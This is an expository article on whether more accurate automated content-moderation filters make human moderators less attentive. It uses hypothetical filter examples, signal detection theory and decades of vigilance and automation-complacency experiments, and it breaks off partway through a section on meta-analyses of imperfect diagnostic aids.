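# How the accuracy of automated content filters affects the attentiveness of human moderators

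## What a more accurate filter changes in a moderator's work

Content moderation means finding posts, images and messages that break a platform's rules or the law, and removing them or limiting who sees them. Large platforms divide this work between software and people. The software, called a filter, scores content or labels it as breaking the rules or not. People, called reviewers or moderators, check the content itself or the filter's verdict on it. Platforms divide the work because of the volume of content. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer a month.

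Platforms rely on reviewers to correct some of the mistakes filters make, but filters are getting better. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, describes a plan for AI to lead enforcement wherever it consistently outperforms the company's existing systems, while people continue to make the most complex and high-impact decisions.

A more accurate filter leaves fewer mistakes for moderators to find, which raises the worry that they will stop looking closely. One proposal is to use a less accurate filter, because it might keep moderators alert, and the benefit of that alertness might outweigh the harm from the extra mistakes. Much depends on what the platform shows moderators.

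### How platforms combine a filter with a reviewer

Under selective automation, the filter handles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to human moderators. It gives each post a score, roughly an estimate of how likely the post is to break the rules. Lykouris and Weng describe a common design in which the platform sets two thresholds. Posts that score above the upper threshold come down, posts below the lower one stay up, and a person reviews the rest. In a 2024 account of its review queue, Meta lists unclear sentiment, complex language and images that depend on context as typical reasons for human review.

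In verdict review, the reviewer sees the filter's flag on a post and confirms or overrides it. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020), a survey by Facebook's AI group, argues that filters should err towards catching too much, because violating content can do severe harm if it stays up, and that reviewers should then make the final decision. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes language models that also point the reviewer to the policy clause a post may have broken. This saves the reviewer some work, but it also gives them a ready-made reason to agree with the flag.

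Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by the British communications regulator, notes that moderators commonly see only content that a classifier has flagged or a user has reported, so they never see violations that the filter missed and nobody reported. To estimate how many there are, a platform has to audit what the filter let through by having someone check a sample of what people are viewing. YouTube does this with a sample of video views, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

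Real systems mix the three. For instance, a platform can combine selective automation with verdict review by showing reviewers the filter's score on a doubtful case. But the three queues contain different things, and a more accurate filter changes each one differently.

### Two filters and 100,000 posts

A filter's precision is the share of its flags that are right, and its recall is the share of all violations that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises recall but reduces precision, because the filter catches more violations and also flags more innocent posts.

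Overall accuracy, the share of all posts judged correctly, is a poor measure of a filter when violations are rare. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) ran a ten-keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 5.9% of which were toxic. The filter judged nearly 95% of all comments correctly but found only a third of the toxic ones.

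Two hypothetical filters screen the same 100,000 posts, of which 2,000 break the rules. Filter X catches 80% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the clean posts. Filter Y catches 99% and wrongly flags 0.1%.

| | Filter X | Filter Y |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,980 |
| Clean posts wrongly flagged, of 98,000 | 1,960 | 98 |
| Total flags | 3,560 | 2,078 |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 55% | about 1 in 21 |
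| Violations missed | 400 | 20 |
| Missed violations among unflagged posts | 1 in 241 | 1 in 4,896 |
| All posts judged correctly | 97.6% | 99.9% |

A reviewer who carefully checks Filter X's flags overrides more than half of them. At half a minute per flag, she encounters a mistaken flag about once a minute. With Filter Y, she encounters one roughly every ten minutes and spends nearly all the rest of her time agreeing with the filter.

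Violations thin out far more in the audit queue. At the same pace, an auditor reading random unflagged posts finds one missed violation every two hours behind Filter X, and one in a forty-hour week behind Filter Y. The example is not extreme, since Wei and colleagues give one in 1,000 as a typical rate of missed violations, which lies between the rates for the two filters. They consider an audit useful if its estimate is within 20% of the true rate with 95% confidence. To meet that standard, a simple random audit needs about 23,000 posts for Filter X and about 470,000 for Filter Y, nearly five times the whole batch. Better sampling reduces the number of posts needed, by up to half in their simulations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system in which a language model labels the daily sample, so people no longer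 read most of it.

A more accurate filter has a different effect under selective automation. Suppose the filter's scores are well calibrated, meaning that 40% of the posts with a score of 0.4 break the rules. Then a queue of posts scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 will contain between 40% and 60% violations, however accurate the filter is. Improving the filter shortens the queue without filling it with posts on which the moderator can easily agree with the filter.

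The cases that remain may even get harder. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. The first comes from gaps in a model's knowledge and can be reduced with more training data. The second comes from people reading the same comment differently, which more data cannot reduce. A better filter clears away the first kind and leaves reviewers with the second, so boredom is much less of a worry in this queue. The large exception is a post that the filter gets confidently wrong, which never enters the queue and comes to light only through a user's report, an appeal or an audit.

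The table also shows why "reliability", a common word in experiments on automation, needs care. A researcher could truthfully call Filter X 98% reliable (posts judged correctly), 80% reliable (violations caught) or 45% reliable (flags that are right). A filter that flagged nothing would score 98% on the first measure, slightly better than Filter X. *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers* (2022) uses the word differently, for a property of a single classification, measured by the classifier's own uncertainty. Two experiments that both compare an 80% reliable aid with a 99% reliable one may therefore have exposed their participants to quite different patterns of errors.

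### Attention, errors caught and team accuracy

The claim that a less accurate filter "keeps people engaged" conflates three quantities: attention, errors caught and team accuracy. Attention is what the reviewer does, such as spending time on a post, opening the thread for context or looking up the policy. Errors caught are the result of that attention, and can be measured as a share or a count. A reviewer who catches half of Filter X's wrong flags catches 980, while one who catches nine in ten of Filter Y's catches 88. Team accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right after both the filter and the reviewer have acted.

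A reviewer's attentiveness and the team's accuracy can move in opposite directions. Even with a perfect reviewer, who corrects every wrong flag and never overrides a right one, Filter X leaves 400 violations up because they never enter her queue. If the reviewer approves every flag unread, the team makes 118 mistakes with Filter Y: 98 wrong removals and 20 misses.

Those two filters differ widely in accuracy, though, and a smaller gap can reverse the result. Another filter might catch 99% of violations, as Filter Y does, but wrongly flag 0.2% of clean posts, or 196 in all. If the extra errors keep its reviewer alert enough to catch 80% of the wrong flags, 39 wrong removals remain. If Filter Y's reviewer has become less attentive and catches only 30%, 69 remain, so the team with the less accurate filter does better. These catch rates are made up, and the case for a less accurate filter depends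 on whether real reviewers change that much in response to so small a difference.

Kivlichan and colleagues give a formula that helps to keep the quantities apart. If the filter alone has accuracy A, a share α of posts goes to reviewers, and the filter is wrong on a share R of those, then

team accuracy = A + α × R.

The formula assumes that reviewers are always right. Lykouris and Weng make a similar assumption in their model, and in *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers* the human decision counts as correct by definition. The assumption is convenient for designing queues, but it removes attentiveness from the problem altogether. To put it back, let h be the share of the filter's errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct verdicts that she wrongly overturns:

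team accuracy = A + α × [R × h − (1 − R) × w].

As the filter improves, R falls in verdict review and the second term inside the brackets begins to dominate. Filter Y, for example, produces 1,980 correct flags and 98 wrong ones. A reviewer who catches all 98 wrong flags but mistakenly clears 5% of the correct ones puts 99 violations back on the platform. The team would have done slightly better without her, even though she may have paid close attention throughout.

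### Why a reviewer stops catching errors

Psychologists use the terms of signal detection theory to describe how people search for something. The target is what the person is looking for, which is a wrong flag in verdict review and a missed violation in an audit. Prevalence is the share of items in the reviewer's queue that are targets. (Platforms use the same word for the share of all content, or of all views, that breaks the rules.) The hit rate is the share of targets that the reviewer reports, equivalent to a filter's recall, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that she reports.

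From these two rates come two further quantities. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell targets from non-targets. Response bias, or the criterion, is how much evidence she wants before she reports one. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, along a normal curve. The same arithmetic works for filters, where the threshold plays the part of the criterion. Filter X has a d′ of about 2.9 and Filter Y of about 5.4. Lowering Filter X's threshold until it caught 99% of violations would not turn it into Filter Y: on the formula's assumptions, it would then wrongly flag about 28% of all clean posts.

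A reviewer's hit rate can fall because sensitivity has dropped or because the reviewer has become more reluctant to report anything. False alarms rise in the first case and fall in the second. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on the fall in detection as people keep watching for brief or rare events, and traces the debate over which of the two explanations is right. *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on the methods of this research, points out that people on long watches often raise almost no false alarms to begin with, so the rate has no room to fall and the two explanations become impossible to tell apart. The audit queue behind a very good filter is likely to have the same problem.

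The falling hit rate may be due to fatigue. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* summarises the resource-depletion account, in which sustained watching is demanding and stressful, and performance declines as the strain builds up. Fatigue should grow with time on the task and ease with rest. A more accurate filter would add to fatigue only to the extent that it makes the work more monotonous.

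Reviewers can also miss errors because they have learned to expect the filter to be right. A reviewer who has agreed with the last 200 flags expects to agree with the next one, and wants stronger evidence before she overrides it. She can do this even when she is rested and well meaning, and experiments on rare targets in airport and medical screening suggest that people do. Finding more errors should weaken this expectation, but rest should not help much.

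She may also be saving effort for good reason. If opening the full thread takes a minute and uncovers a mistake once in 21 flags, a reviewer with a quota may sensibly skip it. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people reduced their effort when the AI's prediction was confident. This explanation predicts that result, but a learned expectation could produce the same pattern. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites a related argument that much of the decline in attention during long watches comes from motivation and a strategic change of criterion, with little loss of sensitivity. Raising the stakes, such as by offering a larger reward for each error caught, ought to bring the effort back.

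Researchers often call people complacent when they miss a machine's failures, but that judgment requires a standard for how much checking is enough. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to calculate one for a flight simulation in which people did several tasks at once and a machine handled one of them. In their model, the best checking schedule was the same however reliable the machine was. When they applied the model to data from earlier experiments, they found that people with a constantly and highly reliable machine had monitored it less efficiently, which makes their lapses hard to justify as a sensible way to divide their attention. The result could differ for a moderator, for whom checking has different drawbacks and benefits. In the studies reviewed in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*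 (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), complacency appeared when other tasks competed with the automated one for the person's attention, which may or may not be the case in moderation.

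## Experiments on watching reliable machines, 1948 to 2010

Psychologists began to study attention to rare events because of wartime radar. *Workload Transition*, a book on how operators cope with changing workloads, describes airborne radar operators who searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, watching their screens for blips on long flights. They had extensive training and good reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

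Mackworth built a test that reduced the job to watching. A pointer moved round a blank clock face in small steps, one a second, but took a double step twelve times each half-hour, at irregular intervals. Participants watched for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double step. In the results he published in 1948, they missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. This decline is the classic example of the vigilance decrement.

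Mackworth found he could prevent most of the decline by giving participants half an hour of rest between half-hour watches, or by telling them after each double step whether they had caught it. Moderators can take breaks, but feedback is harder to arrange, because a moderator who wrongly approves a flag may never learn of the mistake unless the user appeals.

Mackworth's clock test involved no automation, so his participants had no machine to trust. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control of industrial plants, connected his finding to automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then leave people the parts that nobody knows how to automate. One of those parts is watching the machine, a task Mackworth had shown people do badly. Bainbridge also expected operators to watch less carefully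 once a machine had run acceptably for a long time. This effect differs from the vigilance decrement because it depends on the machine's record and would occur even in a rested operator.

Bainbridge doubted the usual remedies for inattention. Plants made operators keep a written log so that they would have to look at the instruments, but people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. A "confirm" button that moderators have to press on every flag may work no better. An alarm could monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge's paper presented an argument but no experiment, and researchers didn't test its claim about a machine's record of reliability for another decade.

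### Constant and variable reliability

Aviation already had a word for what Bainbridge feared, "complacency", which NASA's incident reporting system used for a lack of vigilance based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Complacency was harder to produce in a laboratory. In an air traffic control simulation for the US aviation regulator, published in 1989, researchers expected people with a fallible computer aid to become less alert and detect fewer problems than people without one, but the results did not support these expectations.

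In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults a flight simulation with three windows. In the first, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre. In the second, they pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level. The third showed four gauges, which automation monitored. Occasionally a gauge's pointer shifted off centre, which counted as a malfunction. When the automation caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. When the automation missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault cleared by itself.

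Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. Reliability here means the share of malfunctions the automation caught, which corresponds to a filter's recall. For some participants, reliability stayed at 87.5%, which left two malfunctions per block for them to find. For others it stayed at 56.25%, which left seven. For the rest, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions, and for the last 20 minutes the automation shut down. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

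The researchers expected automation with constant reliability to make people less attentive. They based this on the psychologist Ellen Langer's proposal that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. Automation whose reliability kept changing should therefore keep people from settling on a fixed view.

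The results fitted this prediction. The constant-reliability and alternating-reliability groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but the alternating group caught significantly more of the automation's misses in each of the other eleven. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. When the automation shut down, the constant group improved but still did not reach the alternating group's level.

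*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the work in full, with 40 participants in two experiments, and found that the gap between the constant and alternating groups opened after about 20 minutes. The experiment did not show that people watch a machine less carefully the more reliable it is, although the paper is often cited for that claim. In a result the 1992 report describes as somewhat surprising, detection did not differ significantly between constant-group participants whose automation missed seven malfunctions per block and those whose automation missed two. Average reliability was about 72% both for the two constant groups combined and for the alternating group, so the alternating group's advantage must have come from the changes in reliability.

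The finding that the level made no difference is weaker than the finding about constancy. Each of the two constant groups probably had about six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between them. The scores are also noisy, because a participant who faces two misses in a block can only score 0%, 50% or 100%.

Even so, the result matters for the idea of using a worse filter to keep people alert. If r is the automation's reliability and h is the share of its misses that the person catches, then together they catch

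r + (1 − r) × h

of all malfunctions. Suppose that people in both constant groups caught half of the misses. The 87.5% automation and its operator would then have caught 94% of malfunctions, and the 56.25% automation and its operator 78%. Whatever the value of h, a steadily less reliable machine leaves the team worse off unless people respond to it by catching a larger share of its misses, and in this experiment they did not detectably do so.

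In the alternating group, the automation had an average reliability of 72% and people detected 80% of the malfunctions it missed, so together they would catch about 94%. A person working with automation at a constant 87.5% reliability would have to catch 55% of its misses to match that. Parasuraman and colleagues found that person and machine together performed better under alternating reliability than under constant reliability, especially after the shutdown. Varying the reliability might therefore be worthwhile, though nothing in the experiment suggests that this requires making the machine worse on average.

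Another result that is often overlooked comes from the second experiment in the 1993 paper. Parasuraman and colleagues found that when people had only the gauges to watch, they detected the automation's misses very efficiently, and variations in reliability had no effect. People had neglected the same kind of machine when they were also busy with a joystick and fuel tanks.

One possible explanation was the screen layout. In the early experiments the gauges sat at the edge, away from the manual tasks, so people may not have looked that far. Singh (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, tested this with twelve non-pilots by moving the gauges to the centre. The automation's reliability stayed at 87.5% for six of them and alternated between 87.5% and 56.25% for the other six. Monitoring was again inefficient only when reliability was constant. The groups were tiny, but the result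 makes it unlikely that the position of the gauges was the main problem. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of training on the automation, and found that high, unchanging reliability increased complacency.

### Whether people catch more when a machine misses more

Other experiments did find that the level of reliability mattered. May, Molloy and Parasuraman, also in 1993, varied how often the automation failed and found that people detected more of its failures when it was less reliable. But even with the least reliable automation, they detected fewer malfunctions than people who monitored the gauges by hand.

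A later experiment shows both the person's detection rate and the joint result. In *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey put 65 engineering students through a newer version of the same flight simulation. Four groups had an alarm that pointed out malfunctions in the gauges but left the student to fix them, and a fifth group had no alarm. Reliability again means the share of malfunctions that the alarm caught, and it stayed constant within each group. The last column of the table is calculated from the others using the formula above.

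| Alarm's reliability | Malfunctions it missed, of 16 per block | Share of those misses that students caught | Malfunctions caught by alarm and student together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 5 | 75% | 92% |
| 75% | 4 | 71% | 93% |
| 87.5% | 2 | 58% | 95% |
| 93.75% | 1 | 51% | 97% |

As the alarm improved, the share of its misses that the students caught fell from three quarters to half, although with 13 students in each group the differences were not statistically significant. The fall is large if real, but it was too small to cancel the benefit of the better alarm. By the last ten minutes, the four groups with alarms no longer differed significantly in how many malfunctions the students and alarms caught together, so the students with poor alarms had largely made up for the extra misses.

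Onnasch and colleagues tracked the students' eyes and found that those with the least reliable alarm came to spend about as much of their time looking at the gauges as the students with no alarm, and lost their early lead in the joystick task. The students with the two best alarms spent a fairly low and steady share of their time looking at the gauges. In this experiment, a less accurate aid increased attention to the gauges at the expense of the other work, without producing a better result.

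The students also estimated how reliable their alarms were. Those with the better alarms guessed too low, putting the 93.75% alarm at about 87% and the 87.5% alarm at about 80%. Yet on average they caught a smaller share of their alarms' misses than students with worse alarms did. This fits poorly with the view that people miss failures because they overrate the machine.

### When failures are very rare

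An aid that misses one malfunction in eight is poor by the standards of both aviation and modern filters. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested a much more reliable system by having people watch for a single automation failure. People detected fewer of the system's misses when it was highly reliable.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, used levels of reliability they considered realistic. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand and monitored several displays for failures, with help from a system that announced and resolved problems. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, report that the levels were 87%, 98% and 99.7%, and that each of the three sessions lasted about 100 minutes. As reliability rose, participants detected fewer of the failures the system missed and reacted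 more slowly to those they did detect.

This differs from the result for the constant groups in 1992, possibly because of the range of reliability tested. At 56.25% reliability, the system missed seven malfunctions in ten minutes, and at 87.5% it missed two. Both rates are high enough to remind the operator that the system can fail. A system that is 99.7% reliable misses about one malfunction in 333, so an operator could work with it for hours without seeing it fail. Filter Y, the hypothetical filter that catches 99% of violations, falls between the two highest reliability levels that Bailey and Scerbo tested.

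Bailey and Scerbo report that monitoring declined as participants spent more time with the system, although Onnasch and colleagues, describing the same work, say that time on task had no effect. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, appears to describe the same two studies. Its abstract also reports a decline, among operators of highly reliable systems. It adds that people who trusted the automation more monitored it less well, and that the complexity of the monitoring was one of the most important influences on performance, which was worst when checking the machine took the most thought.

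A person using the 87% system would have to catch almost 98% of its misses to match the 99.7% system working alone, so these findings do not show that an operator would be safer with the 87% system. The case for attention is that a reliable system can suddenly fail. Parasuraman and colleagues argued that complacency could limit performance after a total failure even if the automation had been between 99% and 100% reliable until then. Something similar can happen when a new slur or type of fake image spreads that a filter does not recognise. The filter's long-run accuracy hardly changes, but for a few days it misses nearly every example, and the platform depends on somebody noticing.

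### The attentional account

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed complacency to the way busy people divide their attention between tasks. People move attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling and towards whatever will go wrong without them. The more attention the manual tasks demand, in this case the joystick and the fuel tanks, the less is left for the automated one. This explains why complacency disappeared when people had only the gauges to watch. A conscientious operator who works hard on the manual tasks may be especially likely to neglect the automated one, so on this account complacency has little to do with laziness.

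The review connects complacency with automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own judgment. This bias leads to two types of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the aid raised no alarm, as when a moderator leaves up a violation that the filter did not flag. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as when a moderator removes an innocent post because the filter flagged it. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both types partly to lapses of attention, which may occur even when a person looks in the right place. A moderator can read the thread under a flagged comment without taking in that the comment was a joke between friends.

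*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not cure it. It also reports that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. Reminding careless moderators to be careful, or adding a second reviewer who sees the same flag, is therefore unlikely to help much.

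Changing the work itself has a better record. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) describes a system that handed the automated task back to the person for a while and then took it over again, either at a set time or only for people whose monitoring had become poor. Both versions improved monitoring. The equivalent for a moderator would be to judge posts for a while without seeing the filter's verdict. This would take some extra reviewing time, since the filter could have helped with those posts, but the filter could stay as accurate as before.

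### How often an operator ought to look

Around 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that most of this research had not shown complacency, because it counted missed failures without comparing how often people looked with how often they should have. Someone with several things to watch cannot watch them all constantly, and will miss some failures even on a perfect schedule.

In the gauge experiments, an undetected malfunction lasted ten seconds, so a participant who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds would catch about half of them, and one who glanced every 30 seconds about a third. To catch them all, she would have to look every ten seconds, or 60 times in a block. With the 87.5% automation, she would find two malfunctions in those 60 glances. Each glance takes her eyes off the joystick task, so she may do better overall to look less often and miss some malfunctions. At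 99.7% reliability, a glance is far less likely to reveal a malfunction, and somebody who hardly ever looks might be behaving quite sensibly. Economists later used much the same reasoning to model reviewers' effort.

The objection is right about the standard of proof, and it applies especially to Bailey and Scerbo's results at very high reliability. It is less convincing as an explanation of the difference between constant and alternating automation. If the constant group had sensibly neglected the gauges to concentrate on other tasks, its members should have done better on those tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the joystick or fuel tasks, and Singh found no sign of such a trade-off either. The alternating group seems to have monitored better without doing worse on the other tasks. With so few participants, a small decline on those tasks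 could have gone unnoticed, but the gain in detection was large.

A defender of the sampling argument could reply that the alternating group had more reason to look. When a machine's reliability changes every ten minutes, a glance may find a malfunction and also gives some idea of how much to rely on the machine for the next few minutes. The constant group had less to learn from looking. That could explain why the groups behaved differently, but not why the constant group gained nothing by looking less.

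When Bagheri and Jamieson applied their sampling model to earlier data, they found that monitoring under constant, high reliability was inefficient but improved over time, whereas complacency should grow as a person gets used to the machine. Participants may have started with a poor schedule for checking the machine and slowly improved it. The model's best schedule is also the same at every level of reliability, which conflicts with the simpler argument that looking is less worthwhile when failures are rarer. How often a person should look depends largely on how heavily a researcher penalizes each glance and each miss, and a platform would have to set its own penalties before it could call a moderator careless.

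### A moderator with one task

A moderator who works through a queue has no joystick task to distract her. In the most similar experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they detected the automation's misses very efficiently whether or not its reliability changed. This result gives no reason to think that a fairly accurate and steady filter would make such a moderator careless.

The gauge experiments cannot show how people would monitor a filter as accurate as the best ones now in use. Their automation left people at least two malfunctions to find every ten minutes, whereas the auditor who checks Filter Y finds one a week. Mackworth's participants also had a single task, with a signal every two and a half minutes on average, and they still detected a smaller share of signals after the first half-hour, so having nothing else to do is evidently not enough to keep people alert.

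The clock test was harsher than moderation in one way, because a participant could miss a double step by looking away for a moment. A post stays on the screen until the moderator decides, so she is unlikely to miss a violation that way. But she may skim a long post or decide before reaching the end, and either could become a habit if hardly any posts turn out to be violations.

Parts of a single task can also compete for attention. If a moderator has a quota, every minute she spends on one post leaves less time for the next. The queue is like the joystick task, because falling behind is immediately visible, and the thread or the user's history is like the gauges, because usually nothing happens if she leaves it unopened. On the attentional account, a tight quota should produce complacency even with only one task on the screen. Bailey's finding about complexity suggests that the neglect would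 be worst where checking takes the most thought, as with sarcasm or coded language. These predictions are extrapolated from people who flew simulated aircraft for a few hours, and a moderator may do her job for years.

The gauge experiments also involved only one kind of error. The automation missed a malfunction and left the green light on, so the participant had to notice the problem without a prompt. An auditor of unflagged posts is in the same position. In verdict review, the mistakes are flags on innocent posts, and each flag prompts the moderator to look. Someone who stops watching a silent machine may still examine its alarms carefully, or may have learned to ignore them after too many false ones.

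## How many errors, and which kind, an aid can make, 2001 to 2015

In papers from 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer, an industrial engineer who studied warnings, distinguished compliance, which is acting when an aid raises an alarm, from reliance, which is staying passive when the aid is silent.

Meyer argued that different errors should affect each response. Someone who hears an alarm needs to know how often alarms are right. This is the aid's precision, and false alarms lower it. Someone whose aid is silent needs to know how often silence is right, which statisticians call the negative predictive value, and misses lower it. If a share p of posts break the rules, and a filter flags a share H of the violations and a share F of the clean posts, then

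precision = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

negative predictive value = (1 − p)(1 − F) / [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H)].

On this reasoning, moderators will learn to dismiss flags if their filter flags too many posts, and to check unflagged posts if it flags too few. In verdict review, moderators see only flagged posts, so they cannot check the others.

Of the posts that Filter X flags, 45% are violations, compared with 95% for Filter Y. But violations are so rare that more than 99% of the posts each filter leaves unflagged are not violations. Sensible moderators would therefore treat the two filters' flags very differently, but treat the posts they leave unflagged in almost the same way.

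### Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether compliance and reliance are separate. Thirty-two students did a joystick task like the one in the earlier flight simulations while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. To spot a failure, they had to work out the gauge's value and judge whether it was within a range such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. After some practice, each student completed 80 half-minute trials, half of which contained a failure. A green or red flash after each trial showed whether the student's answer was right.

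One group had no aid, and another had a perfect aid that spoke an alert at every failure. The third group's aid gave alerts for all 40 failures but also on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were right on 48 of the 80 trials, an overall accuracy of 60%. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

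| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to report a failure | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Seconds to report a failure after a correct alert | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Share of the aid's errors that students accepted | – | – | 35% | 5% |

The false alarms did more harm than the misses. They made students slow to act even on correct alerts, apparently because the students double-checked the gauge first. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its rare alerts as quickly as students with the perfect aid.

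The false alarms also reduced reliance, which does not follow from Meyer's argument. Because this aid never missed a failure, its users could safely have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded. Dixon and colleagues measured joystick errors in the seconds before any alert or failure. The average was 243 in this group, 182 in the group with misses, and roughly 100 to 130 in the other two. The difference between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant, but students with the false-alarm aid clearly tracked worse than those with the perfect aid, apparently because they watched the gauge when they had no need to.

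A rough estimate from the students' responses is that those with the false-alarm aid would have been right on about 82% of trials, and those with the miss-prone aid on about 89%. Both are well above the 60% that each aid achieved alone, so the students were paying attention. But an unbiased student with the unaided group's sensitivity would have been right about 93% of the time. The aids' errors made students pay more attention to the gauge, but their answers were no better than those of people without an aid.

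The experiment had only eight students in each group, and it tested an extreme case, an aid that gave a false alarm on four out of five quiet trials. Dixon and colleagues suggest that the number of alerts may itself have been disruptive. They also point out that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so people may come to regard an aid that gives many false alarms as generally bad.

A later experiment made the two kinds of error equally visible. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, with a "target" or "no target" cue before every image and feedback after every answer. In two of the groups, the "no target" cues were right 90% of the time. Students relied on these cues when the "target" cues were right 95% of the time, but when the "target" cues were right only 75% of the time, neither measure of the students' decisions showed significant reliance. Varying the accuracy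 of the "no target" cues had no significant effect on compliance. Conspicuousness is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Students in every group also did worse than they would have by following the cues blindly. The better cues had a d′ of 3.03, but the students who used them reached only 2.33 in their last block.

Other experiments fit Meyer's original distinction better. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked people's eyes as they flew a simulated drone. An aid with many misses drew their gaze away from searching the ground, while one with many false alarms made them slower to shift their attention after an alert.

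One result even favours false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, had student pilots do a tracking task while monitoring for conflicts with other aircraft. According to Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, an aid with four false alarms for every miss led to better accuracy and better performance on the other task than one with equal numbers of each. This makes sense if a false alarm requires only a quick check, while the possibility of a miss requires constant watching. The speed of the check probably matters a great deal, and the gauge that Dixon and colleagues used took considerable effort to read.

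### Ignoring alarms or checking them all

A moderator can read a flagged post before deciding, which makes her much less likely to dismiss flags. Schuler summarises four experiments that Manzey and colleagues ran in 2014 with a simulated chemical plant. When participants could not look up the data behind an alarm, they ignored many alarms from an aid with low precision. When they could look it up, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. But they began to ignore alarms again when their other task became more demanding, and a moderator with a tight quota may do the same with flags.

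Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, describe two responses to frequent false alarms: people ignore the alarms, which harms safety, or check all of them, which reduces productivity. A filter that flags too much might therefore make moderators read each post, but they would get through fewer. As an alternative, Wiczorek and Manzey studied alarms that show how likely a problem is, much as a platform might show moderators the filter's score.

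Schuler's meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that people checked more when an aid was less accurate. They were more likely to accept alarms without checking when the aid's precision was higher, and to accept silence without checking when its negative predictive value was higher. Checking appeared somewhat more sensitive to the accuracy of silence (slope −0.90) than to that of alarms (slope −0.52), but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

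Gérard and Manzey found a similar sensitivity to misses in 2010. When an alarm's precision fell from 90% to 70%, compliance dropped by about a quarter. Reliance dropped by about as much when the negative predictive value fell only from 98% to 93%. Moderation filters operate in a much narrower range. At 93%, 70 in every thousand unflagged posts would break the rules, compared with about four in a thousand behind Filter X.

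### The 70% estimate

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon tried to work out how unreliable an aid can be before people do better without it. Reliability here means the share of the aid's judgments, both alarms and silences, that were right. They collected experiments that compared people with an imperfect aid to people with none. Later accounts of the number of experiments range from 16 to 22, but Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, and Schuler both count 35 comparisons.

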